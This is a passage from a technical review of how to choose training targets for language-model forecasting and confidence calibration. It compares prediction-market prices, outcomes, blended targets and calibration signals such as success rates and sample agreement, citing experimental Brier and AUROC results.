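AlphaBet's model searches for its own evidence, so it can improve by finding better articles or by estimating better probabilities from them. To separate the two effects, Ye and colleagues gave the same articles to different models. Using articles found by the trained model improved every model's Brier score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the articles were held fixed, the trained model's score was about 0.06 better than the original model's. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, the skill that Levy's models had to learn from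 prices.

None of these models got stuck at 50%, so training on outcomes doesn't necessarily cause the failure Levy reported. Avoiding it doesn't require tens of thousands of questions either, since AlphaBet used about a thousand events. But these results can't show whether prices or outcomes are the better training signal. No experiment here trained the same model on the same questions with each signal, and Levy's scores measure how far forecasts are from market prices, while the others measure how accurately forecasts predict events.

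*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues from a simulation that market prices are better training targets when the training data contain few similar events, and outcomes are better when they contain many. If the prices share an error, averaging them doesn't remove it. For example, if a kind of event happens 30% of the time and its price is always 35%, the squared error of the average price stays at 0.0025, while the expected squared error of the average outcome is 0.21 divided by the number of events. The average outcome is therefore more accurate with more than 84 events. There might be that many close precedents for a monthly economic statistic, but perhaps never for a presidential election.

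Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) avoid both signals in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. They found that forecasts with faulty reasoning were right about as often as those with sound reasoning, so an outcome is a poor test of any single piece of reasoning. Instead, they use another model, which isn't shown the outcome, to grade how a forecaster searches, weighs evidence and revises its probability. This grading, a new way of managing the forecaster's notes and some fine-tuning on examples together lowered the Brier score of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.221 to 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions.

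### Blending prices with outcomes

A target can also combine a price with an outcome. Lee and colleagues describe an early version by Halawi and colleagues, who accepted forecasts up to 15 points from the price in the direction of the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted as correct.

In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) used a blend to predict whether announced takeovers would go through, with prices taken from the stock market. Suppose a buyer offers $50 a share, the shares would fall to $30 if the deal collapsed, and they now trade at $47. The implied probability of a good outcome for shareholders is (47 − 30)/(50 − 30), or 85%. A good outcome means that the deal closes or a higher bid replaces it.

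The target for the probability of a bad outcome is

α(1 − m₇) + (1 − α)z

where m₇ is the implied probability of a good outcome seven days after the forecast date, and z is 1 if the deal ended badly and 0 otherwise. The weight α is 0.3 when the companies announce the deal and falls smoothly to zero as it nears its conclusion. If m₇ is 90% at the start, the target is 0.73 for a deal that later collapses and 0.03 for one that doesn't.

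Jajal and colleagues blend the market price with the outcome because training on outcomes alone encourages overconfident forecasts, especially early in a deal. With a weight of 0.3 on the price, the blend has about half the outcome's chance variance (0.7² = 0.49) and 30% of any error in the price. Near the end of a deal, little uncertainty is left to smooth, so the target can rely on the outcome.

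Jajal and colleagues take the price from a week later because trading just after an announcement is often erratic, and traders need time to absorb the news. But the later price also reflects events from that week. If a regulator objects on the third day, the target for the first day's forecast goes up, although the model could not have seen the objection. In an efficient market, such surprises raise and lower prices equally on average, so they add noise to the targets without biasing them. But they fine-tuned GPT-4o on written examples, which doesn't reliably average out noise. The outcome reflects even more later news than the price does.

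Hindsight also shaped the reasoning in those examples, which GPT-5.1 wrote knowing how each deal had ended. It was told to cite only earlier evidence but to emphasize what had proved important. This could make outcomes look more predictable than they were, but removing the hindsight worsened the system's main Brier score from 0.151 to 0.183.

Removing the price from the targets worsened the score to 0.181. The part of the score due to poor calibration rose from 0.039 to 0.081, while the part that reflects how well forecasts separate good deals from bad improved slightly, from 0.112 to 0.100. The price therefore helped by restraining the model's confidence rather than by helping it identify risky deals.

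### Can a price-trained model beat the market?

If a price is the true probability given everything in a model's inputs, the model can at best match it, and any difference makes the model's forecast worse. To do better than the market, the model needs inputs that help predict the price's errors.

Because random errors average out in training, a model with as much information as the traders could become more accurate than the prices it was trained on. If prices missed the true probability by ten points in random directions, the model could improve on their Brier score by up to 0.01. Levy's models had only a few paragraphs per question, so missing information probably hurt their accuracy far more than this averaging could help. Averaging would also not remove errors that similar markets share. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using prices alongside outcomes if the aim is to surpass the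 market.

There may not be much to gain. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting systems, estimates the possible advantage over a well-calibrated market at 0.01 to 0.03 in Brier score. Models trained without price targets have also fallen short of the market. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a Qwen model to search the web and forecast, with outcomes as the reward. Here are its results beside two of the others (each row uses different questions):

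| Model | Training signal | Model's Brier score | Market's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 14B | Outcomes | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| Afifi and colleagues, 35B | Outcomes | 0.254 | 0.189 |
| Chai and colleagues, 35B | Graded reasoning | 0.147 | 0.134 |

Afifi and colleagues' model slightly outperformed Claude Opus 4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.256 (lower is better), but always stating 50% would have scored 0.250. They had chosen questions with uncertain outcomes, those with market prices between 10% and 90%. Training still reduced the model's expected calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128.

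Showing a model the current market price helps it match the market but rarely beat it. Given the price, the models that Afifi and colleagues tested scored between 0.186 and 0.215, compared with 0.189 for the price itself. In *ForecastGym* (2026), another benchmark, the market scored 0.176, better than both the best of four models (0.217) and a blend that gave the market 80% of the weight (0.179). *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) reports that models trained to predict outcomes from a market's trading history also did not beat its latest price.

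A model can be less accurate than the market and still contain information that the price lacks. Suppose the price of an event is 50%, its true probability is 62% and the model's forecast is 90%. The model's error is larger than the market's, but betting that the event will happen would make money on average. In a simulation, Turtel and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model made $52 on bets that cost $433. Nearly all the profit came from markets priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices were far from 50%, the model did no better than chance. All the models in the simulation made a profit, even the untrained one, so the quoted prices may have been easier to beat in the simulation than in real trading.

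The takeover system is the clearest case of a model beating a market-based probability. On 404 deals, its Brier score was 0.151, compared with 0.199 for the stock market's implied probability after rescaling. This score gives failed deals as much total weight as successful ones, although only about one deal in seven fails. Even so, most of the system's advantage came from distinguishing deals that would succeed from those that would fail, which rescaling can't improve. Outcomes made up at least 70% of its targets, and it read detailed research on each deal, so its success doesn't show that training a model to copy prices is enough.

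When an event already has an active market, looking up the price is simpler than training a model to guess it. A price-trained model would be most useful for questions that nobody trades. Levy's test doesn't cover such questions, because its questions came from the same 512 high-volume markets as the training data.

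## How far a market price or crowd forecast is a probability

Levy's Polymarket models and the takeover system both learned from prices as if they were probabilities. If a share in an event costs 60 cents, that could mean that traders give the event a 60% chance on average, or that events with this price happen 60% of the time. Either can be true without the other, and both can be false. A price is a good confidence target when the second is true.

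### What traders believe at 60 cents

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out what one can infer about traders' beliefs from a price under simple assumptions. There are many traders, and none can move the price alone. Their budgets are unrelated to their beliefs, the simplest case being equal budgets. They are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their expected winnings. If "Yes" shares cost 60 cents and "No" shares cost 40 cents, traders who think the event is more than 60% likely therefore spend their whole budgets on "Yes", and everyone else spends theirs on "No".

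Each Yes share needs a matching No share. If a fraction s of the traders buy Yes, the two sides balance when

s/0.60 = (1 − s)/0.40

which gives s = 0.60. A price of 60 cents therefore means that 60% of traders put the chance above 60%, but not how far above.

The average belief is lowest if the Yes buyers think the chance is barely over 60% and the others are certain the event won't happen, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36. It is highest if the Yes buyers are certain the event will happen and the others put the chance just under 60%, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. For any price π, the limits are π² and 2π − π². They are much closer together when the price is near $0 or $1. At 95 cents, the average belief must lie between 90% and nearly 100%.

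Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this is a worst case, because few people stake everything on a small difference of opinion. They considered traders who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, a standard way to model caution about risk. A trader with wealth y and belief q then buys

y(q − π)/(π(1 − π))

shares, where a negative number means betting against the event. Purchases and sales balance when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. For other attitudes to risk, Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated traders whose beliefs were spread evenly over ten percentage points. The price was usually within one point of the average belief.

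They also applied their model to the 2004 US presidential election. The day before the vote, a share in George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls showed that about 62% of people thought he was more likely to win than his opponent. Across a range of assumptions about risk and the spread of beliefs, the price and the polls implied an average belief between 54% and 59%. Manski's limits on the average belief at the same price are 30% and 80%.

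Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), an early response to Manski, argued that the average belief was irrelevant because supporters of prediction markets claim only that prices predict events well. The average belief is also irrelevant to training, because a price that matches it perfectly is still a bad target if traders are wrong on average. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges, now have enough settled markets to test how well prices predict events.

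### Long shots and favorites

In many betting markets, bets on unlikely outcomes lose more on average than bets on likely ones. Economists call this the favorite–longshot bias. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found it in 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. Buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit.

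These losses make the prices look less accurate as probabilities than they are. Someone who buys 5-cent contracts that win 3% of the time loses 40% of their money on average, but a model that learned 5% from the price would be off by only two percentage points, which adds 0.0004 to its expected Brier score. According to Bürgi and colleagues' regression, contracts priced at 5 cents won about 3.4% of the time, and those at 95 cents about 96.5%.

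The size of the loss also depends on how researchers average. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent, though the 95% confidence interval ran from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. When every market counted equally, the loss was 6%. When they grouped related markets into events, such as all the candidates in one election, and counted every event equally, the result was a 4% gain. Read as probabilities, these prices were off by less than 0.25 percentage points on average under all three methods.

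Averages over all subjects can hide larger errors. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on both exchanges to estimate how prices should be corrected. If prices have no general tilt toward Yes or No, the corrected probability is

p* = p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b)

An exponent b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and one below 1 means that they are too extreme. The table applies Le's exponents for Kalshi to a price of 70 cents:

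| Subject | 3–6 hours before closing | 2–7 days before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 75% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 68% | 71% | 81% |
| Crypto | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 71% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 65% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 70% | 71% | 69% |

Politics had an expected calibration error of 0.117, while every other subject's was between 0.007 and 0.022. Political prices were also too close to 50% on Polymarket, with an average exponent of 1.45.

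By contrast, Bürgi and colleagues measured a smaller favorite–longshot bias in politics than in most subjects, and it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They counted each contract's price once a day, over at most the last ten days, while Le gave more weight to prices at which more contracts changed hands and included much earlier trades. When Le counted every Kalshi trade equally, the exponents for politics fell by 0.33 on average. The bias may therefore be concentrated in a few heavily traded markets.

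Le found that large trades on Kalshi's political markets carried worse information than small ones. The exponent was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single contracts. The difference on Polymarket was smaller and could be due to chance. The Jerusalem Post reports on other research in which prices moved closer to the eventual result when skilled traders made up more of the activity. These findings are compatible if many of the people making large political bets are not especially skilled.

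Weather markets show the opposite bias shortly before settlement. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied 2,189 markets on a city's highest temperature of the day. Temperature ranges priced between 75 and 95 cents six hours before the usual peak won about ten percentage points less often than their prices implied. This agrees with Le's results for Kalshi.

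Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, examined 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey and found that prices were well calibrated from four hours to half an hour before the close. In the last ten minutes, however, hockey teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won. Moshrefi suggests that traders with losing positions overpay to limit their losses. Part of the effect may instead come from measuring time backward from the end of the game, which traders can't know in advance. If the losing team ties the score and forces overtime, the minutes before the tie no longer count as the last ten, so the trades that do count come disproportionately from games in which the losing team failed to catch up.

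### The confidence a model would inherit

Suppose a model learns from political prices a few days before settlement, and events priced at 70 cents happen 83% of the time. The model learns to state 70% for these events, which makes it underconfident and gives it an excess Brier score of 0.13², or about 0.017. By Lee and colleagues' comparison of prices with outcomes, the average outcome of nine similar events would be a more accurate target than the price. In sports, where Le's average gap is 0.8 percentage points, it would take more than 3,000 similar events for the average outcome to be more accurate.

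Developers could correct prices with Le's formula before training on them, but its exponents are uncertain. Le estimates that about half of the variation among them is noise. They also differ within politics, from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts on the Trump administration and from 1.53 to 2.87 for Electoral College contracts. Qiu and Qiu fitted a more flexible correction to weather prices from December to May and tested it on prices from July. It did not improve overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount, partly because the overpriced favorites were a small share of all contracts.

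### Forecasts from people who don't trade

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus ask people for probabilities directly and score them afterward. A site can combine the forecasts on each question by taking their mean or median, and it can give more weight to recent forecasts or to people with good records. Some researchers collect forecasts only from "superforecasters", the people who did best in earlier tournaments.

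A plain average of forecasts tends to be too cautious because it doesn't combine the forecasters' separate evidence. Suppose an event starts out at 50%, and three people each find an independent piece of evidence that would justify 70% on its own. Their average is 70%. But independent evidence multiplies the odds, so someone who knew all three pieces would put the odds at (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. Random errors also pull the average toward the middle when the right forecast is near 0% or 100%, because a person who should say 97% can be too high by at most three points but too low by much more.

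The usual remedy, called extremizing, pushes the average away from 50% with the same formula as Le's correction. An exponent of 3 turns 70% into 93%, which is right for the three people in the example. If they had all read the same article, the original 70% would have been right. The best exponent therefore depends on how much of their evidence forecasters share, and someone has to estimate it from questions with known outcomes.

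Wolfers and Zitzewitz's reply to Manski notes that the average belief is an efficient estimate if each trader's belief is the true probability plus random noise. That is less reassuring if traders instead hold different pieces of evidence and don't learn from the price, because a price equal to their average belief is then not extreme enough. This might be one reason why political prices are too close to 50%, though Le considers several others, including strong disagreement between partisan traders.

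Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared prices with the forecasts of people who didn't trade. Probability Football was a free contest in which about 1,320 players per game gave each team's chance of winning. Over four seasons of American football, market prices were close to the average forecast but somewhat further from 50%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz attribute the difference to traders' caution about risk, but it would also appear if the average forecast were too close to 50%.

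In the 2003 season, two entries copied market prices, one from a real-money exchange and the other from a play-money one. They finished seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000. The markets therefore beat nearly every individual, but this doesn't show that they would beat a well-combined forecast from all the players.

The contest also shows how prizes can distort forecasts. Its scoring rule rewarded honest probabilities, but only the top three players won money, which can encourage gambling. About 40% of players stated 0 or 100% in at least a tenth of their games, which was a losing strategy. Wolfers and Zitzewitz left these players out of their analysis, but a developer who trained on a raw average would include them.

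More recent comparisons have no clear winner. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) cites earlier work in which markets often matched or beat polls on the same questions, and expert forecasters beat leading language models. Georgetown University's *Wisdom of Crowds* (2026) cites a February 2026 Federal Reserve report that found markets significantly better than traditional tools for forecasting macroeconomic variables. The average scores of Metaculus and Polymarket don't show which is more accurate, because the two sites cover different questions at different times. Le points out that a fair comparison needs the same questions and the same time before settlement.

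### Thin markets and missing questions

Most markets attract little money. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counts 435,672 settled markets on Polymarket, with an average trading volume of $108,866 but a median of $5,817. In a market with the median volume, one $3,000 bet is about half of all trading, so the price may be little more than one person's opinion.

Heavy trading doesn't guarantee an unbiased price either. Bürgi and colleagues found favorite–longshot bias even in the fifth of Kalshi contracts with the highest volume. The bias was strongest in the fifth with the lowest volume, but only by about 40% compared with the highest-volume fifth.

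A gap between the best offers to buy and sell also limits how precise a price can be. In May 2025, Kalshi had a market on whether US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. Buyers could get a Yes share for 32 cents or a No share for 72 cents, equivalent to selling Yes at 28. A trader who thought the chance was 30% had no reason to accept either offer. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) found very wide gaps on the cheapest tenth of Polymarket contracts and attributed them more to a shortage of people offering trades than to a preference for long shots. Kalshi also allows only whole-cent prices from 1 to 99 in these data, so an event with a chance of one in 10,000 would still have a target confidence of at least 1%.

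The questions that have markets are not a random sample, because an exchange needs questions it can settle clearly by a certain date and traders prefer some subjects to others. Two-thirds of Kalshi trades in Le's data were on sports, and two-thirds of Polymarket purchases in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data were on cryptocurrencies. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) counts only 2,821 markets that could help monitor serious risks, with a median volume of $82,000.

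This selection affects the confidence a model learns to give when it has little information. Only 38% of settled Kalshi markets ended in Yes, and 24% of those on weather, because many are about which of several outcomes will occur or whether a number will pass a threshold. A model that learns to start from such a rate could be badly wrong on questions phrased differently. Markets also don't cover most of what people ask a chatbot, such as whether its explanation of a medical test is correct.

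### Manipulation and settlement

Before the 2024 US presidential election, one trader bet so heavily on Donald Trump that some observers suspected an attempt to manipulate Polymarket's price. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) argues that the trader was making the market more accurate, since Trump won and the bets stood to earn almost $50 million. But one result is weak evidence. If Trump's true chance had been 50%, bets that pushed the price from 50 to 60 cents would have made it less accurate, yet they would still have looked right after he won.

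In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang examined more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. According to DL News, they concluded that much of the volatility came from traders reacting to one another. DL News also reports that a single trader can move a market on Polymarket, which doesn't cap the size of bets. One distorted price does little harm in a training set of thousands, but a large bet on an election can shift the prices of many related contracts in the same direction, and those errors don't average out.

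Trading volume can mislead too. In wash trading, people trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look busy. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe excluded purchases by accounts that dealt mostly with a few others, which can be a sign of wash trading. These accounts were 18% of the total but spent only 4% of the money.

Insider trading, by contrast, can make prices more accurate. ACDC found that bets of at least $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less won 25% of the time in political markets, compared with 14% across Polymarket. ACDC treats this as a warning sign, but the comparison doesn't adjust for price, so the political bets may have been on more likely outcomes.

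Even when traders are honest and well informed, a market price measures the chance that the exchange will settle the market as "Yes", which may differ from the chance of the event as most people would describe it. In the market on the ceasefire between Israel and Iran, for example, intercepted missiles didn't count as a violation. Suppose an event is 95% likely, but the exchange has a 10% chance of settling the market the wrong way. The fair price is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, and a model trained on such prices learns to be underconfident about the event itself.

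Political questions seem especially hard to settle. In Le's data, 98.6% of all Kalshi markets past their closing date had a definite result, but only 94.1% of the political ones did. Developers can give the model each market's rules during training, as Levy did, so it can learn how the rules affect the price. But someone who later asks whether a ceasefire will hold probably won't supply any rules, and the model will have to guess what counts as a violation.

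## Five kinds of target compared on the same answers

Experiments on market prices, annotators' votes and success rates have used different models and questions, so their scores don't show which source gives the best targets. An invented example allows a direct comparison. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and it says Sydney eight times and Canberra, the right answer, twice. Suppose also that 30 out of 100 people choose Sydney and the rest choose Canberra, and that a teacher model answers Canberra with 99% confidence. These are the possible targets for the answer "Sydney":

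| Source | Target | Excess Brier score | Event that the number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement | 0.80 | 0.64 | Another answer from this model would be Sydney |
| Success rate | 0.20 | 0.04 | Another attempt by this model would be right |
| Outcome label | 0 | 0 | This answer is right |
| Vote share | 0.30 | 0.09 | Another person from the same pool would choose Sydney |
| Teacher's own confidence, copied over | 0.99 | 0.98 | The teacher's answer, Canberra, is right |
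| Teacher's grade | 0.01 | 0.0001 | "Sydney" is right, in the teacher's judgment |

The chance that Sydney is Australia's capital is zero, so the excess Brier score is the square of the target confidence. The table has no row for markets because nobody trades on a settled fact.

The success rate looks good here partly because "Sydney" is wrong. The two correct answers get the same target of 0.20, which gives each an excess Brier score of 0.64. Over all ten answers, the average excess is 0.16 for the success rate, 0.09 for the vote share, 0.64 for agreement and 0.78 for the copied confidence.

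*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the 0.16 to the variance of the model's outcomes, which a Brier score for individual answers includes. In the example, this variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The success rate suits confidence stated before the model answers, and using it to judge answers already given adds this variance to the score.

The outcome label gets a perfect score on any answer because the score measures distance from the label itself. A model in use has to produce a confidence without the label, so the important comparison is how well it can learn from each target.

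### Training on five targets

Wang and colleagues tested this on real answers, in an appendix to their paper on CalibSFT. They had Qwen3-8B attempt mathematics problems ten times each and selected 300 problems at each success rate from 10% to 90%. They kept one right and one wrong solution to each problem, which gave 5,400 solutions to 2,700 problems. If q is the success rate and z is the outcome label, the five targets were:

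- **Success rate:** q, the same for both solutions to a problem. Wang and colleagues call this CSFT, after the method of Jang and colleagues.
- **Token probability:** (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. This is the target of an earlier method called UaIT.
- **Sample agreement:** m/10, where m is the number of the ten solutions in the same cluster, as in SaySelf.
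- **Judge's score:** s/10, where s is a model's grade from 0 to 10, as in LoVeC.
- **Mix:** 0.5q + 0.5z, the CalibSFT target. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, a right solution gets 0.65 and a wrong one gets 0.15.

They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on each target. The models learned by predicting text, so the loss was cross-entropy. They learned to reason only from right solutions but learned to state confidence from both kinds, except that the agreement model saw only right solutions. The first row of the table, from the paper's main results, gives the scores of the untrained model on the same eight mathematics benchmarks:

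| Target | AUROC of the targets | Brier score of the targets | AUROC after training | Brier score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Success rate | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Token probability | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Sample agreement | – | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Judge's score | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Mix | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

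The mix did best on every measure. Wang and colleagues argue that its advantages as a target carried over to the trained model, but the targets' own scores are weak evidence for this. Half of the mix is the outcome label, so every right solution gets at least 0.55 and every wrong one at most 0.45, which guarantees an AUROC of 1. Cacioli reports a similar figure for trivia. Success rates had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test questions, where the model was almost always consistently right or consistently wrong, but the model trained on such targets reached only 0.774.

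The selection of solutions also put the success rate at a disadvantage. Each problem had one right and one wrong solution with the same target, so the success rate's AUROC had to be 0.50. Its Brier score was 0.32, worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time, because half the solutions were right even for problems that Qwen3-8B solves nine times out of ten. The same targets would have scored 0.18 with right and wrong solutions in their natural proportions.

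After training, only the mix clearly improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Training on success rates mainly made the model less overconfident, which cut its Brier score from 0.33 to 0.19. Training on token probabilities cut the score to 0.24, about what the untrained model, with its 59% accuracy, would get by always stating 59% confidence.

Wang and colleagues trained on success rates a second time as part of another test, and the two runs differed by only 0.002 in AUROC and 0.0075 in Brier score. By that rough standard, the mix's 0.06 lead over success rates in AUROC is well beyond chance, but its 0.014 lead in Brier score is only about twice the difference between the two runs.

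### Choosing the mix

The general form of the mixed target is

λq + (1 − λ)z

where λ is the weight on the success rate. Wang and colleagues prove that, over all of a model's attempts at a problem, this target averages the model's chance of solving it. This is true for every λ, so the proof gives no reason to prefer 0.5.

They argue for λ = 0.5 because it is the largest weight at which every right solution still gets a higher target than every wrong one. At λ = 0.75, a right solution to a problem the model solves 10% of the time gets a target of 0.325, while a wrong solution to one it solves 90% of the time gets 0.675.

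They trained a model at each of five weights on the same 5,400 solutions. They tested these models on the mathematics benchmarks and on eight other sets of questions, including trivia, reading comprehension and logical reasoning:

| Weight on success rate (λ) | AUROC, mathematics | Brier score, mathematics | AUROC, other questions | Brier score, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.719 | 0.332 | 0.657 | 0.452 |
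| 0 (outcome label only) | 0.681 | 0.325 | 0.592 | 0.389 |
| 0.25 | 0.780 | 0.188 | 0.669 | 0.299 |
| 0.5 | 0.797 | 0.177 | 0.678 | 0.308 |
| 0.75 | 0.759 | 0.200 | 0.658 | 0.284 |
| 1 (success rate only) | 0.733 | 0.199 | 0.572 | 0.357 |

The outcome label on its own would have had a perfect AUROC and Brier score before training, yet training on it produced the worst model for mathematics. Two features of the experiment explain much of the difference between this result and the good results that ConfTuner and RLCR got from outcome labels.

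ConfTuner and RLCR use squared error as the loss, while cross-entropy on targets of 0 and 1 teaches a model to write whichever of the two is more likely.

The other is the selection of solutions. Half the solutions to every problem were right, so the outcome labels averaged 0.5 even for problems the model almost always or almost never solves, and contained no information about which problems were hard. The selection also distorted the mix, though less. The two mixed targets average 0.70 for a problem solved 90% of the time and 0.30 for one solved 10% of the time.

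Outside mathematics, a weight of 0.5 gave the best AUROC, but a weight of 0.75 gave the best Brier score. No weight beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always stating 50%. Training on success rates alone left the model worse at ranking its answers than before training.

Even the mix's small gain in AUROC on other questions, from 0.657 to 0.678, may not be reliable. Wang and colleagues' full version of CalibSFT, which used 34,900 solutions and success rates from 50 attempts per problem, had an AUROC of 0.612 on the same questions, below the untrained model. Further training with RLCR raised its AUROC to 0.713.

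The full version used an equal number of solutions at each target value, so its targets averaged about 50%. This made the model far too unsure of easy questions. On GSM8K, it was right 95% of the time, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31. RLCR brought the ECE back to 0.03. Without this balancing, the model put 76% of its confidences at the extremes, but its average Brier score (0.166 against 0.173) and AUROC (0.817 against 0.799) were slightly better. Balancing is therefore mainly useful as preparation for reinforcement learning.

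### What a token probability measures

If a model answers in a single token at temperature 1, sample agreement estimates that token's probability. In the Canberra example, it would be about 0.8 for "Sydney". For a long solution, the average over tokens depends mostly on how predictable the wording is. Suppose a model writes a 100-token solution in which every token has a probability of 0.95 except one, a wrong step, which has a probability of 0.10. The target is 0.93, compared with 0.95 for a solution without the wrong step.

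In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 91% of the token-probability targets fell between 0.7 and 0.9, and they barely separated right solutions from wrong ones. Token probabilities may reflect the difficulty of a problem more than whether a particular attempt succeeded. The experiment would have hidden any information about difficulty because it paired a right and a wrong solution to each problem.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, used the same formula to measure confidence but did not train on it. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of GSM8K questions correctly and 35% of those in the harder GSMHard. Its ECE was 0.12 on GSM8K and 0.32 on GSMHard. Averaging over only the final answer's tokens raised the ECE to 0.17 and 0.62, respectively. A final answer can be very likely given the reasoning before it, even if that reasoning is wrong. The full solution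 contains somewhat more evidence about whether the answer is correct, because average token probability tends to rise in solutions that end correctly and fall in those that don't.

Labels can correct the scale. Ma and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits a curve from confidence to accuracy that never slopes downward. On GSMHard, it cut the ECE of the answer-token probabilities from 0.62 to 0.06. But applying the same curve to GSM8K raised the ECE there by 0.19. A correction learned on hard questions, where confident answers are often wrong, can lower confidence far too much on easy ones. Developers who want to use token probabilities as targets therefore need labeled questions about as hard as those the model will face.

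### How fair was the test?

Sample agreement did worst in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but the comparison was a poor test of it. The agreement model trained for 40 steps and the others for 80, though it had half as many solutions and so went through them about as many times. Its training data also lacked wrong solutions, but that may not explain the result either. When Wang and colleagues separately trained the full version of CalibSFT to state confidence only after right solutions, its AUROC fell only from 0.80 to 0.78.

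A more likely cause is how Wang and colleagues measured agreement. They converted each solution to a vector with an embedding model and clustered solutions whose vectors were nearly identical. The simplest method in mathematics is to compare final answers. Under that method, the agreement for a correct solution would have equaled the success rate, because all correct solutions to a problem have the same final answer.

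The resulting targets show that the clustering often went wrong, separating solutions with the same answer and sometimes combining right ones with wrong ones. About 22% of the targets were 0.1, meaning that no other solution was in the cluster, although only 11% of the problems had a single right solution. Another 3% were 1.0, meaning that all ten solutions were in one cluster, although every problem had at least one wrong solution.

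The experiment also couldn't test the main danger of agreement, which is high confidence in a repeated mistake. The agreement model was given no wrong solutions, and the selection left out every problem that Qwen3-8B never solved. In the larger collection with 50 attempts per problem, 61% of the mixed targets were exactly 0 or 1, meaning the model always or never solved the problem. On those problems, the success rate, the outcome label and the mix are the same number. A natural sample would therefore make these three targets look more alike and could make agreement look worse.

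The judge's scores were the second-best targets before training but led to the second-worst Brier score after it. The judge gave 57% of the solutions a 9 or 10, although only half were right, and gave 27% a 0 or 1. A model that learns the most common target from scores like these will often write a very high number. The model trained on the judge's scores had a Brier score of 0.323, almost the same as the 0.325 from outcome labels alone, which also cluster at the two ends. The poor result may therefore be due as much to the loss as to the judge. Training on the judge's scores with squared error would separate the two effects, but every model in the comparison used cross-entropy.

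The experiment did not include human votes or market prices. Mathematics problems with known answers are a poor test of both, because a vote adds little to an answer key and no market exists for these problems.

### Other comparisons

When Li and colleagues compared ConfTuner (outcome labels) with SaySelf (sample agreement), they also tested LACIE, a method that takes its targets from a model's judgment. These are the average ECEs over their five datasets:

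| Base model | Untrained | Outcome labels | Sample agreement | Model's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Qwen | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Ministral | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The Llama results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often mislead people, are especially relevant to unfamiliar inputs. The ECE was 0.38 before training. It fell to 0.20 with outcome labels and 0.32 with agreement, but rose to 0.44 with a model's judgment. A judge model that has learned a popular misconception will approve answers that repeat it, which may explain the increase.

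Targets based on checked answers did best in both experiments. But in each one, the best target came from the researchers' own method, and the methods in Li and colleagues' comparison also differed in their losses and training sets. EliCal's results also support using correctness labels, so the evidence that they help is fairly strong, though it is weaker for any particular way of using them.

Meyer and colleagues tested two models on 100 trivia questions without training them. The confidence the models stated with their answers had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, while agreement with three further samples had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79. Training these models to state this agreement as their confidence could replace a good signal with a poorer one, though three samples give only a coarse measure of agreement.

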